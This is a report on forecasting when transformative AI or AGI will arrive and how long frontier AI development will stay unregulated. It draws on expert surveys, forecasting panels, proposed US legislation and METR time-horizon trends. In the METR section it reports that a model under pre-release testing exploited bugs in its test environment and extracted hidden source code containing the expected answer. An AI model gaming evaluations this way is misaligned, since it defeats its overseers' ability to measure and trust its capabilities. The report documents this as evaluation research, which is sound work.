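# When Transformative AI Might Arrive, and How Long Its Development Will Stay Unregulated

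## What is being forecast, and when development counts as unregulated

AI forecasters estimate when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or influence. Governments, companies and researchers use these estimates to decide how soon they must act. Much of the work concerns transformative AI, which means AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Anyone planning for it also needs to forecast when governments will impose binding rules on how companies develop the most advanced ("frontier") systems. The window of unregulated development lasts until those rules take effect or transformative AI arrives, whichever comes first.

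By the end of this report, readers should be able to estimate the window's length or check someone else's estimate. To do so, they need to work out what a forecast predicts and on what assumptions, correct a developer's schedule and budget against the record of similar projects, judge how fast a legislature can move, and combine the two dates as probabilities. They also need to choose policies that still make sense if the estimate is wrong by several years, as it easily could be.

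### The milestones

The term "transformative AI" comes from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it first by its effect, the comparison with the two revolutions, and then added a more detailed test because the comparison left so much to judgment. An AI system passes the test if it fits any one of these descriptions:

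- It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing another technology that then drives a transition on that scale.
- It could do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the work that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
- It is itself the main driver of the transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

A system can meet this test and still lack many human abilities. One that only read papers, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments would count if it sped up science enough. The bar is still high. Muehlhauser reports in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it. Other writers use the word more loosely. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes three levels of transformative AI and puts only the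 highest, "radically transformative", on a par with the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by ability. It means AI that matches or beats skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work, though forecasters set the bar at different heights. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, defines AGI as systems that do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes a well-educated adult as the standard and scores AI on ten equally weighted cognitive abilities, with AGI at 100%. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sets a much higher bar in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which requires an AI to be at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The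 group also forecasts an earlier milestone, the Automated Coder, which arrives when the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. Some researchers doubt that a single threshold exists. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) describes Google DeepMind's framework as treating intelligence as continuous and many-sided, with stages along the way.

Surveys of AI researchers use two further terms. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines high-level machine intelligence as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labor is achieved when the same is true of every occupation. For both, respondents were asked to exclude work where being human is the point, such as jury service, and to consider only whether machines could do the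 work, not whether they would be adopted. Respondents placed the two milestones decades apart, even though they look nearly identical, since an occupation is made up of tasks.

Even specialists define these labels differently and sometimes misread them, so it is safer to rely on the definition than the label. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) used HLMI for machines that beat the median paid human at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, a lower bar than "every task". The RAND report describes full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment, although the survey's wording rules out that requirement. Grace and colleagues think some of their respondents may have misread the question in the same way.

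### From a working system to a changed society

Sarma and colleagues separate capability, deployment and social transformation because forecasters in different fields predict different stages. A capability exists once some system has it, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment comes later, when widely used products and workflows include it. Social transformation begins when the effects show up in productivity, labor markets, national security or geopolitics. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

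The gaps can be long. Electrification raised productivity across US manufacturing only two to four decades after factories began to adopt it. AI could move faster, because software reaches customers over the internet (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months) and a capable enough system might help with its own rollout. Governments can also delay the release of a finished system. In June 2026 OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6 openly but, at the US government's request, gave it only to a small group of partners. The administration cleared a broad release in July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

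The date that matters for the window is when the capability first exists. A dangerous system can do harm before anybody sells it, and development rules introduced after it exists can't affect how it was built. Karnofsky's detailed test suits this purpose because it mostly concerns what a system could do, whereas it may take a generation to settle whether a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution has happened.

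### A timeline is a spread of dates

A proper timeline gives, for every year, the probability that the milestone will have arrived by then, though people often give only one year. The median is the date by which that probability reaches 50%, and the 10th and 90th percentiles are the dates by which it reaches 10% and 90%. Grace and colleagues built timelines of this kind by asking each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability, fitting a smooth curve through each respondent's pairs, and averaging the curves.

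Most timelines have a long right tail because the milestone cannot arrive before today but can arrive decades late if some obstacle proves hard to overcome. The AI Futures Project noted another reason in a discussion of its model. It projects that growth in computing power and human research labor will slow over time, which spreads the uncertainty over more years.

Because of the long tail, a forecast's likeliest date, median and average can be years apart, so it matters which one is quoted. Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2026 gives a 10% chance of arrival within 2 years, 50% within 8 and 90% within 32. If a lognormal (a standard skewed curve) is fitted to those points, the likeliest date is in mid-2029, the median is at the end of 2034 and the average is in 2041. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* criticized newspapers for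 comparing the likeliest year in an old forecast with later figures based on medians. The forecasters had moved their dates later, but by less than that comparison implied.

For planning, the probability of early arrival often matters more than the median date. A policy that takes four years to put in place will be too late if the milestone arrives within three, even if the median forecast is much later.

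### Forecasts that depend on an assumption

A conditional forecast applies only if a stated assumption holds. Grace and colleagues asked about high-level machine intelligence on the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption". An unconditional forecast has to account for the chance of such a disruption.

The AI Futures Project admitted in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it had not been clear about which kind of forecast it was making. Its supplementary materials implied that its forecasts were adjusted for non-technical slowdowns, but some of its forecasters were explicitly assuming there would be none. The project now forecasts what happens if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it.

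An unconditional forecast is the average of the conditional forecasts, weighted by the probability of each condition. Suppose the chance of transformative AI by 2032 is 50% if nobody slows development and 10% if somebody does. If the chance of a slowdown is 30%, the overall chance is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10%, or 38%. Someone estimating the window should normally start from the 50%, because they forecast regulation separately. Starting from the 38% would count regulation twice, once as a reason for AI to arrive late and again as the event that ends the window.

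### When the window closes

The window closes when transformative AI arrives or when binding rules on its development take effect, whichever comes first. For example, if the rules take effect in 2031 and the technology arrives in 2034, the window closes in 2031. If the technology arrives in 2029 instead, the window closes that year, before the rules take effect.

A rule is binding when it places a legal duty on developers that an authority can enforce. Company promises and bills that have not passed do not qualify. Neither does the June 2026 US executive order on frontier models, which only invites companies to submit unreleased models for review up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the order also forbids any mandatory licensing of model development.

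The Center for American Progress, an advocacy group critical of the administration, argues that this review is voluntary in name only. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to them. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 launch. The argument is persuasive about release, since a company that has watched a competitor lose its product will not treat a government request as optional. It is much weaker about development, because both companies had already built their models and neither episode involved a limit on training the next one.

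A Hoover Institution paper makes the same distinction between governing how people use AI, such as in hiring or medical diagnosis, and governing the development of more capable systems. Development can remain unregulated even when the rules on use are strict and well enforced.

Rules on development vary just as much in what they require. The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, is a useful example because it combines several kinds of duty.

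**A duty to publish a safety plan** would require large developers to write, publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The government would set the plan's minimum contents, but nobody would have to approve it before a company trains a model.

The bill would require a yearly outside audit of whether the developer had kept to its own plan. Because a company can comply perfectly with a weak plan, the bill would also make the very largest developers hire a verifier to judge whether the plan is good enough. The verifier would have no power to stop anything but, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), would have to refer any imminent catastrophic risk it found to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

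**A license** requires the developer to get permission first. The FRONTIER Act requires licenses for verifiers but not for developers. A Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, comes closer. According to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, nobody could deploy an advanced system unless its developer took part in a federal evaluation program. But a requirement that applies only at deployment can miss a lot of activity. The FRONTIER Act, for instance, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a company using its own model to speed up its own research would not be deploying it. To end the period of unregulated development, a license would have to be required before training.

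The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The AI Kill Switch Act, another bill from the same month, would give a similar power to the Secretary of Homeland Security. It would also require developers to keep the technical means of shutting their systems down (Office of Rep. Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). A power to suspend development can restrict it more than an audit does, but has little effect until an official uses it.

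Development can therefore be regulated in one sense but not in another. Some US states have already enacted a duty to publish, while compulsory outside audits remain rare and newer state bills have dropped the shutdown duty, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) found. A forecast of when "regulation" will arrive means little unless it names the duty and the jurisdiction, and it should also say when the duty begins to apply. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would allow at least a year after enactment before the first plans and audits were due. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes the related criticism that the evaluations and audits in one blueprint for federal rules depend on earlier steps the blueprint doesn't state.

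### Two kinds of overoptimism

Developers, like other people, tend to underestimate the time and cost of their own projects, even when they know that similar ones overran. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. It may lead a developer to count on finishing before any rules arrive.

Policymakers and safety researchers tend to overestimate how much time they have, and may plan on years of study, drafting and testing that they will not get. Sarma and colleagues note that some credible forecasters, including leaders of frontier AI companies, expect AGI within one to four years. If those forecasters are right, AGI could arrive before much of the preparation that the RAND report itself recommends is finished.

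Assuming that everything takes longer than expected does not fix both errors, and it can make the second one worse. Imagine a start-up founder who plans to build a transformative system in two years and expects no license requirement for three. An adviser points out that comparable projects took twice as long as planned, and the founder sensibly moves the finish to year four. A senator's aide hears of the delay, decides that the whole field is running late, and lets a bill wait for the next Congress. The aide is wrong to relax, because the window depends on whichever developer finishes first. If five companies each have a 15% chance of finishing within three years, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56%. Obstacles common to all five would lower that probability.

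The opposite correction can also backfire. Suppose a minister has a ten-year program for AI regulation, with the first three years set aside for study. A forecaster persuades the minister that there is a one-in-four chance that someone will build transformative AI within three years. The minister warns the public and adds that no law could be ready in time. The founder hears this, concludes that three years is realistic and that no rules will interfere, and puts the old two-year plan and budget back into the pitch to investors.

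## Reading expert surveys, forecasting panels and prediction markets

Most of the timelines that reach ministers and investors come from surveys of AI researchers, standing panels of forecasters, public forecasting platforms and the heads of AI companies. In late 2026, someone looking for a date could find 2028, 2042, 2050 and 2098, each given as roughly the year when machines will be able to do people's work. Some of that spread is real disagreement, but much of it comes from differences in whom the organizers asked, when they asked, and how they worded the question.

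### Surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts runs the best-known series of expert surveys, with rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that almost all the questions stayed the same through the first three rounds. Changes in the forecast dates across those rounds therefore mostly reflect changes in what researchers think or in which researchers answered.

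Grace and colleagues ran the 2023 round of their survey in October and received answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The respondents' combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence (machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people) a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. For full automation of labor, which applies the same standard to every occupation, the corresponding dates were 2037 and 2116.

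| Round | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 50% chance of full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 or 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

Accounts of the 2022 round's forecast differ by a year. The first announcement, *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), gave 2059, while Sarma and colleagues report a 13-year shift from the 2022 forecast to 2047, which implies 2060.

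The 48-year drop in the other column makes the change in opinion look larger than it was. When a group's combined probability rises slowly from year to year, a modest change in its estimates moves the median by many years. Suppose the probability rises by half a percentage point a year around 2100. If the group raises its estimate by ten percentage points at every date, its median moves 20 years earlier.

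AI Impacts ran the latest round of its survey in December 2024 but didn't publish the results until September 2026. It wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article on the results. Staff of the frontier companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at those venues. AI also advanced a great deal in the 21 months before the results appeared. For both reasons, the survey's estimate of 2042 is probably later than the date a fuller sample would give today.

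### How wording and arithmetic move the date

No one has fully explained why researchers expect machines to master every task half a century before they master every occupation. Grace and colleagues point to differences between the two sets of questions. Only the task questions include the assumption that science continues without major disruption. The occupation questions follow a series of questions about particular jobs, and thinking through real jobs may make full automation seem harder. Anyone who quotes only one of the two dates is implicitly choosing between them.

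Forecasts for the same milestone also vary with how the question is framed. Some respondents name the years by which they expect a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of reaching it. Others are given a set of future years and state a probability for each, and their answers tend to imply later dates. Sarma and colleagues put the effect of framing, with the definition held constant, at 10 to 15 years, two or three times the change between the 2023 and 2024 rounds.

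The headline year also depends on how analysts fit a curve to each respondent's answers and combine the curves. Both steps require judgment, as Adamczewski (2024) pointed out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* If three researchers put the chance of a milestone by 2040 at 90%, 20% and 10%, the average is 40% but the median is 20%. AI Impacts uses the average, so a minority who are confident the milestone will come soon can make its headline year earlier.

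Survey results can differ greatly with a different definition of AGI and a smaller sample. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reported that 22.3% of them said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five. About two-thirds therefore thought AGI was here or at most five years away. However, Cybernews used a much less demanding definition than AI Impacts, requiring only that AGI do a wide range of intellectual tasks, including tasks outside its original training, as well as a well-trained person.

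### A panel that answers again and again

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, instead puts new questions to the same people every month through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel as a way to map the views of experts and the general public side by side. At its launch in 2025, the panel had more than 300 experts in computer science, industry, economics and policy, 60 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments), and about 1,400 members of the public.

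Because the same people return, the institute can tell whether individuals have changed their minds, which AI Impacts cannot do by comparing its rounds. It can also score panelists on questions that resolve within a year or two.

The experts' forecasts differed little by profession in the first three waves. The institute compared the professions in pairs on each suitable question and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons, not many more than chance would produce. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found academics more skeptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier companies. The two results seem to conflict but may be compatible. Only 20 of the panel's 76 industry experts worked for one of five leading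 AI companies, so comparisons using the whole "industry" group could easily miss a difference between experts at those companies and everyone else.

The institute asked about AGI in the panel's eighth wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. To count as AGI, a system must be on sale and must outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do this at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. They also gave the year in which they expected this, assuming it happens.

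In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave the milestone an 80% probability. The experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. A footnote to the announcement words the milestone differently, as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, so anyone quoting these dates should give the definition too.

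### Turning the conditional date into an overall one

The 2050 date is conditional on the panel agreeing that AGI has arrived this century, which has an 80% chance. The overall probability for any year is therefore the conditional probability multiplied by 0.8.

| By the end of | If it happens before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

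The overall median is the year when the right-hand column reaches 50%. That requires a conditional probability of 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%, which is halfway between the 50% at 2050 and the 75% at 2065. A straight line between those points gives roughly 2057. If the superforecasters' dates are spaced like the experts', their 2047 becomes about 2054. A forecaster who gave AGI less than a 50% chance this century would have no overall median before 2100.

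This calculation treats the panel's medians as one person's beliefs, which they are not. The expert with the middle probability may not be the expert with the middle year. Imagine a panel of three:

- Ana gives AGI a 95% chance this century and, if it comes, a median of 2035.
- Ben gives it 80% and 2070.
- Carla gives it 40% and 2050.

The panel's medians are 80% and 2050, so the shortcut would give a date somewhat after 2050. But Ana's overall median is about 2036, Ben's is later than 2070 and Carla has none this century, so Ben's is the middle one and the shortcut is off by perhaps two decades. The sound method is to convert each person's forecast first and then take the median of the results. Without the individual answers, 2057 is only a rough correction to 2050.

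Another question from the same wave may be more useful for estimating the window of unregulated development. Panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and Level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. On average, experts gave a 24% chance to Level 9 and 11% to Level 10, for a total of 35% for an impact at least comparable to agriculture's. An impact of that size is close to the definition of transformative AI, and 35% is well above the 20% in the table for AGI by 2039.

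Part of the gap may come from comparing an average with a median, since a few very high answers raise an average. But AI could also transform society without outperforming strong professionals in every office job. The question was about impact, which lags behind capability, so the experts who gave those answers should expect the capability even sooner. A planner who treats 2050 or 2057 as the likely end of the window probably assumes too much time.

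### The dispute over the scenario question

The panel's first wave, in summer 2025, included a question that led to a public correction. The institute described "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked panelists what percentage of the panel would choose each description as the best match when that date came. It then reported the average answers as probabilities, giving a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress.

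Critics complained that even the slow scenario described a lot of progress, and that people who expected less had no lower option. In that scenario, AI could handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person around eight hours, and household robots in some homes could load a dishwasher. One of the report's authors replied that "best match" covers worlds beyond either end of the scale, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already come true. This is a reasonable defense of the question but a weaker one of the headline, because readers could not tell that the "slow" share included people who expected hardly any progress.

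The more damaging criticism was that panelists had predicted what share of the panel would call progress rapid, rather than the probability that it would be rapid. Suppose one panelist is sure that progress will be ambiguous and that 23% of colleagues will call it rapid. Another sees a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone calls it rapid, and otherwise expects no one to. Both might answer 23%, even though only the second thinks a majority might call it rapid.

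The institute chose this format because it can count votes in 2030 and reward accurate predictions of them, whereas nobody can directly measure which scenario came true. But it accepted the criticism, and by early December 2025 it had changed its report and announcement, which now state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Older summaries still describe the figure as a "23% chance".

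The AGI question in wave 8 avoids this mistake by asking for the probability that a majority will agree, but it still depends on a vote. Panelists could argue for years over whether an existing system meets the definition in *every* occupation.

### Metaculus and prediction markets

Metaculus is a website where anyone can post a forecast, revise it and earn a score once the answer is known. The site combines the forecasts into a single distribution. In 2020 the median date for the first "general AI system" was 2062, according to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026). In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues reported that estimates under the site's AGI criteria had fallen from about 50 years away to about five years from 2025, or around 2030. The forecast can change daily, so anyone citing it needs to give the date they read it.

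It also needs the resolution criteria, the conditions under which the site will declare the question settled. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, reproduces them as they stood in April 2026. The system must pass an adversarial Turing test, in which judges ask hard questions to expose the machine. It must also be able to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or an equivalent, from written instructions when connected to suitable robotic hardware.

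These conditions could move the date in either direction. An AI that could run a research laboratory would not meet them if robotics lagged behind, so the question might resolve years after the window had closed. But each of the two tests requires only one demonstration. The developer doesn't have to sell the system or keep its running cost within five times that of human labor, as the LEAP definition requires. The two forecasts are about 20 years apart, and some of that gap must come from these differences.

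The crowd is also self-selected, and people who volunteer to forecast AI may expect more from it than most people do. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* noted that volunteers in another forecasting exercise gave a median of 2030 for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task. But an early date doesn't by itself make someone a worse forecaster. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that participants with earlier timelines scored about as well on near-term questions as those with later ones.

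Metaculus users submit forecasts but don't trade, so it isn't a prediction market, though it is often called one. In a prediction market, people buy contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%. This works best for events in the near future. Suppose a contract on AGI within ten years costs 30 cents and a trader thinks the true probability is 35%. Holding it for the full ten years gives an expected return of about 1.6% a year, less than many savings accounts pay, so the trader doesn't buy, and the price stays uncorrected. A trader who expects AGI to upend the economy may also doubt that the winnings will be worth much.

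### What company leaders have said

The heads of AI companies tend to give the earliest dates, usually in a speech or interview and without probabilities. In May 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said AGI would arrive by 2029 or 2030, according to NDTV. In August 2025 he had said five to ten years, possibly at the lower end, so his estimate had changed little. Sam Altman of OpenAI told a summit in India in February 2026 that AGI could come within two years, or by 2028. NDTV also reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to be better than humans at almost everything not much later than 2027. Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably arrive in 2025 or 2026.

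The most recent statements are harder to use. When OpenAI released its Astra model in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, hinted that the AGI era might be starting, according to Insider.gr, which cited a Bloomberg article. The hint came without a definition and can't be checked. The same month, Amodei called for slower development and warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of out-of-control models might be able to take over the internet, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant. His warning dates a particular danger, so it doesn't belong in a table of AGI forecasts.

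AI company leaders have an incentive to name early dates because these attract investors and staff, but they have also seen models that outsiders have not. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that the leaders were only slightly too optimistic over the previous 18 months, while experts and superforecasters underestimated progress. The leaders' dates deserve some skepticism but should not be ignored.

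### A checklist for any quoted date

Before using a date from any of these sources, establish six things.

1. Milestone: what must the system do, and must it also be on sale, affordable or able to control a robot? Each extra requirement can push the date past the point at which the window closes.
2. Condition: does the date assume that AGI arrives this century, or that nothing disrupts research? Convert a date of the first kind with the multiplication above. Keep the second assumption if the chance of regulation enters the estimate separately.
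3. Sample: who was invited, who answered, and who was missing? A date from 25 frontier researchers and a date from 1,580 published authors describe different groups, and the larger sample need not be the better informed.
4. Wording: did people name a year, give a probability for a fixed year, or predict how others would vote? If two forecasts differ by less than 10 or 15 years and used different wording, they may not disagree.
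5. Date of elicitation: when did people answer, as opposed to when did the results appear? Even a few weeks can matter. Before wave 8 closed, the evaluation group METR had measured a model whose time horizon (the length of task it can complete at a given success rate) was already within the range the median panelists forecast for the end of 2026.
6. Incentives: what does the forecaster gain by being right, and what by being early or late? An anonymous researcher loses nothing by a careless answer, a panelist may earn a reward for accuracy, and a chief executive may close a funding round long before anyone can check the date.

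## Extrapolating from what AI systems can already do

Forecasters can extrapolate from measured performance instead of collecting opinions through surveys and panels. They record how well AI systems do on a test, work out how fast the scores are rising, and project the trend to the level they care about. Readers can check the arithmetic and redo it when a new measurement comes out. But forecasters still have to judge how fast the scores will rise and how high they need to get, so two people who accept the same measurements can make forecasts that differ by years.

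### How METR measures a time horizon

The most widely used measurements are METR's time horizons. An AI agent's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. The agent usually finishes them several times faster.

The tasks in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded. For example, training a simple classifier takes a person about 45 minutes, and training a robust image model takes about four hours. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average to try most of the tasks, and uses the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts as the task's length. Because these people are new to each problem, a "two-hour task" takes two hours for a new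 hire or a freelancer, and possibly much less for someone who already knows the project.

Each agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

P(L) = 1 / (1 + (L / H₅₀)^β)

Here P is the chance of success, L is the task's length in human time, H₅₀ is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which P is 80%. For an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the 50% horizon is 17.4 hours and the 80% horizon is 3.1 hours, so β is about 0.8. Extending that curve would put the 99% horizon at about three and a half minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% figure because it would need many more very short tasks to measure one properly.

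At a model's 50% horizon, its success rate can vary widely from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The newest results, and the limits of the test

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the figures in METR's data file as of October 2026, with 95% confidence intervals.

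| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 4.9 h (2.7–10.4) | 49 min (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | 5.9 h (3.3–13.6) | 66 min (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 12.0 h (5.3–60.6) | 70 min (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Feb 2026 | 6.4 h (3.9–11.6) | 90 min (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 | Mar 2026 | 5.7 h (3.1–12.8) | 54 min (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Apr 2026 | 17.4 h (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 h (1.6–6.7) |

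The intervals are wide because the suite has few long tasks. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. Opus 4.6 had already solved some of the hardest tasks, which left METR with little evidence of the upper limit of its ability. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artifact.

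Cheating makes long time horizons even harder to measure. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and caught it exploiting bugs in the test environment more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's 50% time horizon is about 11 hours if METR counts cheating as failure, 71 hours if it drops those runs, and over 270 hours if it counts cheating as success. METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust.

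In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Time horizons on tasks that a computer can check are still growing exponentially.

### Projecting the trend

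If the horizon doubles every d days, then after t days it is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

where H₀ is the starting horizon. To find when it reaches a target H, turn the formula round: t = d × log₂(H/H₀).

In May 2026, METR published an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. Reaching one working month, or 167 hours, would take about a 54-fold increase, which is 5.75 doublings. METR's fit to models released since 2023 has a doubling time of 129 days, so the horizon would reach a month after 742 days, in May 2028. METR's first estimate, based on models going back to 2019, was seven months per doubling, which would move the date to September 2029.

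The May 2028 date depends more on the chosen success rate than on uncertainty about the starting point. It moves to September 2028 if the true 80% horizon was 1.6 hours, the bottom of its interval, and to December 2027 if it was 6.7 hours, the top. Using the 50% horizon of 17.4 hours, for the same model and tasks, gives July 2027, ten months before the 80% date. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, emptysqua.re's review of METR's original paper, the trend reaches month-long tasks at a 50% success rate some time between 2027 and 2031.

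The estimated doubling time of 129 days has a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days, which spreads the one-month date from December 2027 to November 2028. The estimate can also change in ways that interval doesn't cover. When METR replaced its task suite in January 2026, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 for the same models (*METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*). Older models scored lower on the new tasks and recent ones scored higher (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). Two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5 rose by 55%. Starting the fit in 2024 instead of 2023 cuts the doubling time to 89 days.

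A month-long horizon isn't a milestone anyone has agreed on. How long must the horizon be before an AI company can do without its programmers? Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project used three years for a time and then one year, in both cases at 80% reliability. The choice changes the date a good deal:

| Target at 80% success | Doublings from 3.1 hours | 129 days each | Seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
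| One working month (167 hours) | 5.75 | May 2028 | September 2029 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 9.3 | August 2029 | October 2031 |
| Three working years (6,000 hours) | 10.9 | March 2030 | September 2032 |

### Whether the curve bends

Those dates depend on the doubling time staying constant. There is a good argument that the doublings must eventually speed up if AI is to become as reliable as skilled people at tasks of every length. Its horizon would then be infinite, and a horizon that keeps doubling at a constant rate never reaches infinity.

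If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting at 129 days, the 80% horizon reaches a month in December 2027, only five months ahead of the constant trend, and three years in October 2028, about 17 months ahead. It becomes infinite in November 2029, because the doubling times add up to a finite total of 129 ÷ 0.1, or 1,290 days.

The 1,290 days don't depend on the starting horizon. If the best AI today could manage only three-minute tasks, but its horizon were doubling at the same rate, the curve would still become infinite on the same day. So assuming that each doubling takes a fixed fraction less time than the one before largely determines the date, however capable current systems are.

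*Timelines Forecast*, the forecast behind the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario AI 2027, used two methods. One extended METR's horizon trend until it reached a "superhuman coder", an AI able to do a company's coding work 30 times as fast as its best engineer. Critics objected that simply extending the trend put this milestone much later than the scenario did. The forecasters replied that they had deliberately departed from a simple extension to account for a recent speedup to about one doubling every four months, possible faster-than-exponential growth, and help from AI systems that fall short of the milestone.

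*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5. Another commenter pointed out that AI 2027's faster-than-exponential curve reached four hours by the end of 2025. The best model measured that December, GPT-5.2, managed 66 minutes, and Mythos Preview came near four hours the following April. The curve was therefore too steep for 2025, but it was off by months rather than years.

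METR's original paper also compared how well different curves fit the data. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, an exponential fit much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date. This is evidence that the trend had not departed from an exponential by then, but only weak evidence about whether it might once AI starts doing much of the work of improving AI.

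The trend could also slow. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January update, argues that the fast growth since 2024 came from companies increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. That spending started low, so companies could multiply it quickly. Once it takes up a sizable part of the computing budget, it can grow only as fast as the budget does. The essay predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. METR's November results show no sign of a slowdown yet.

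### The AI Futures Model

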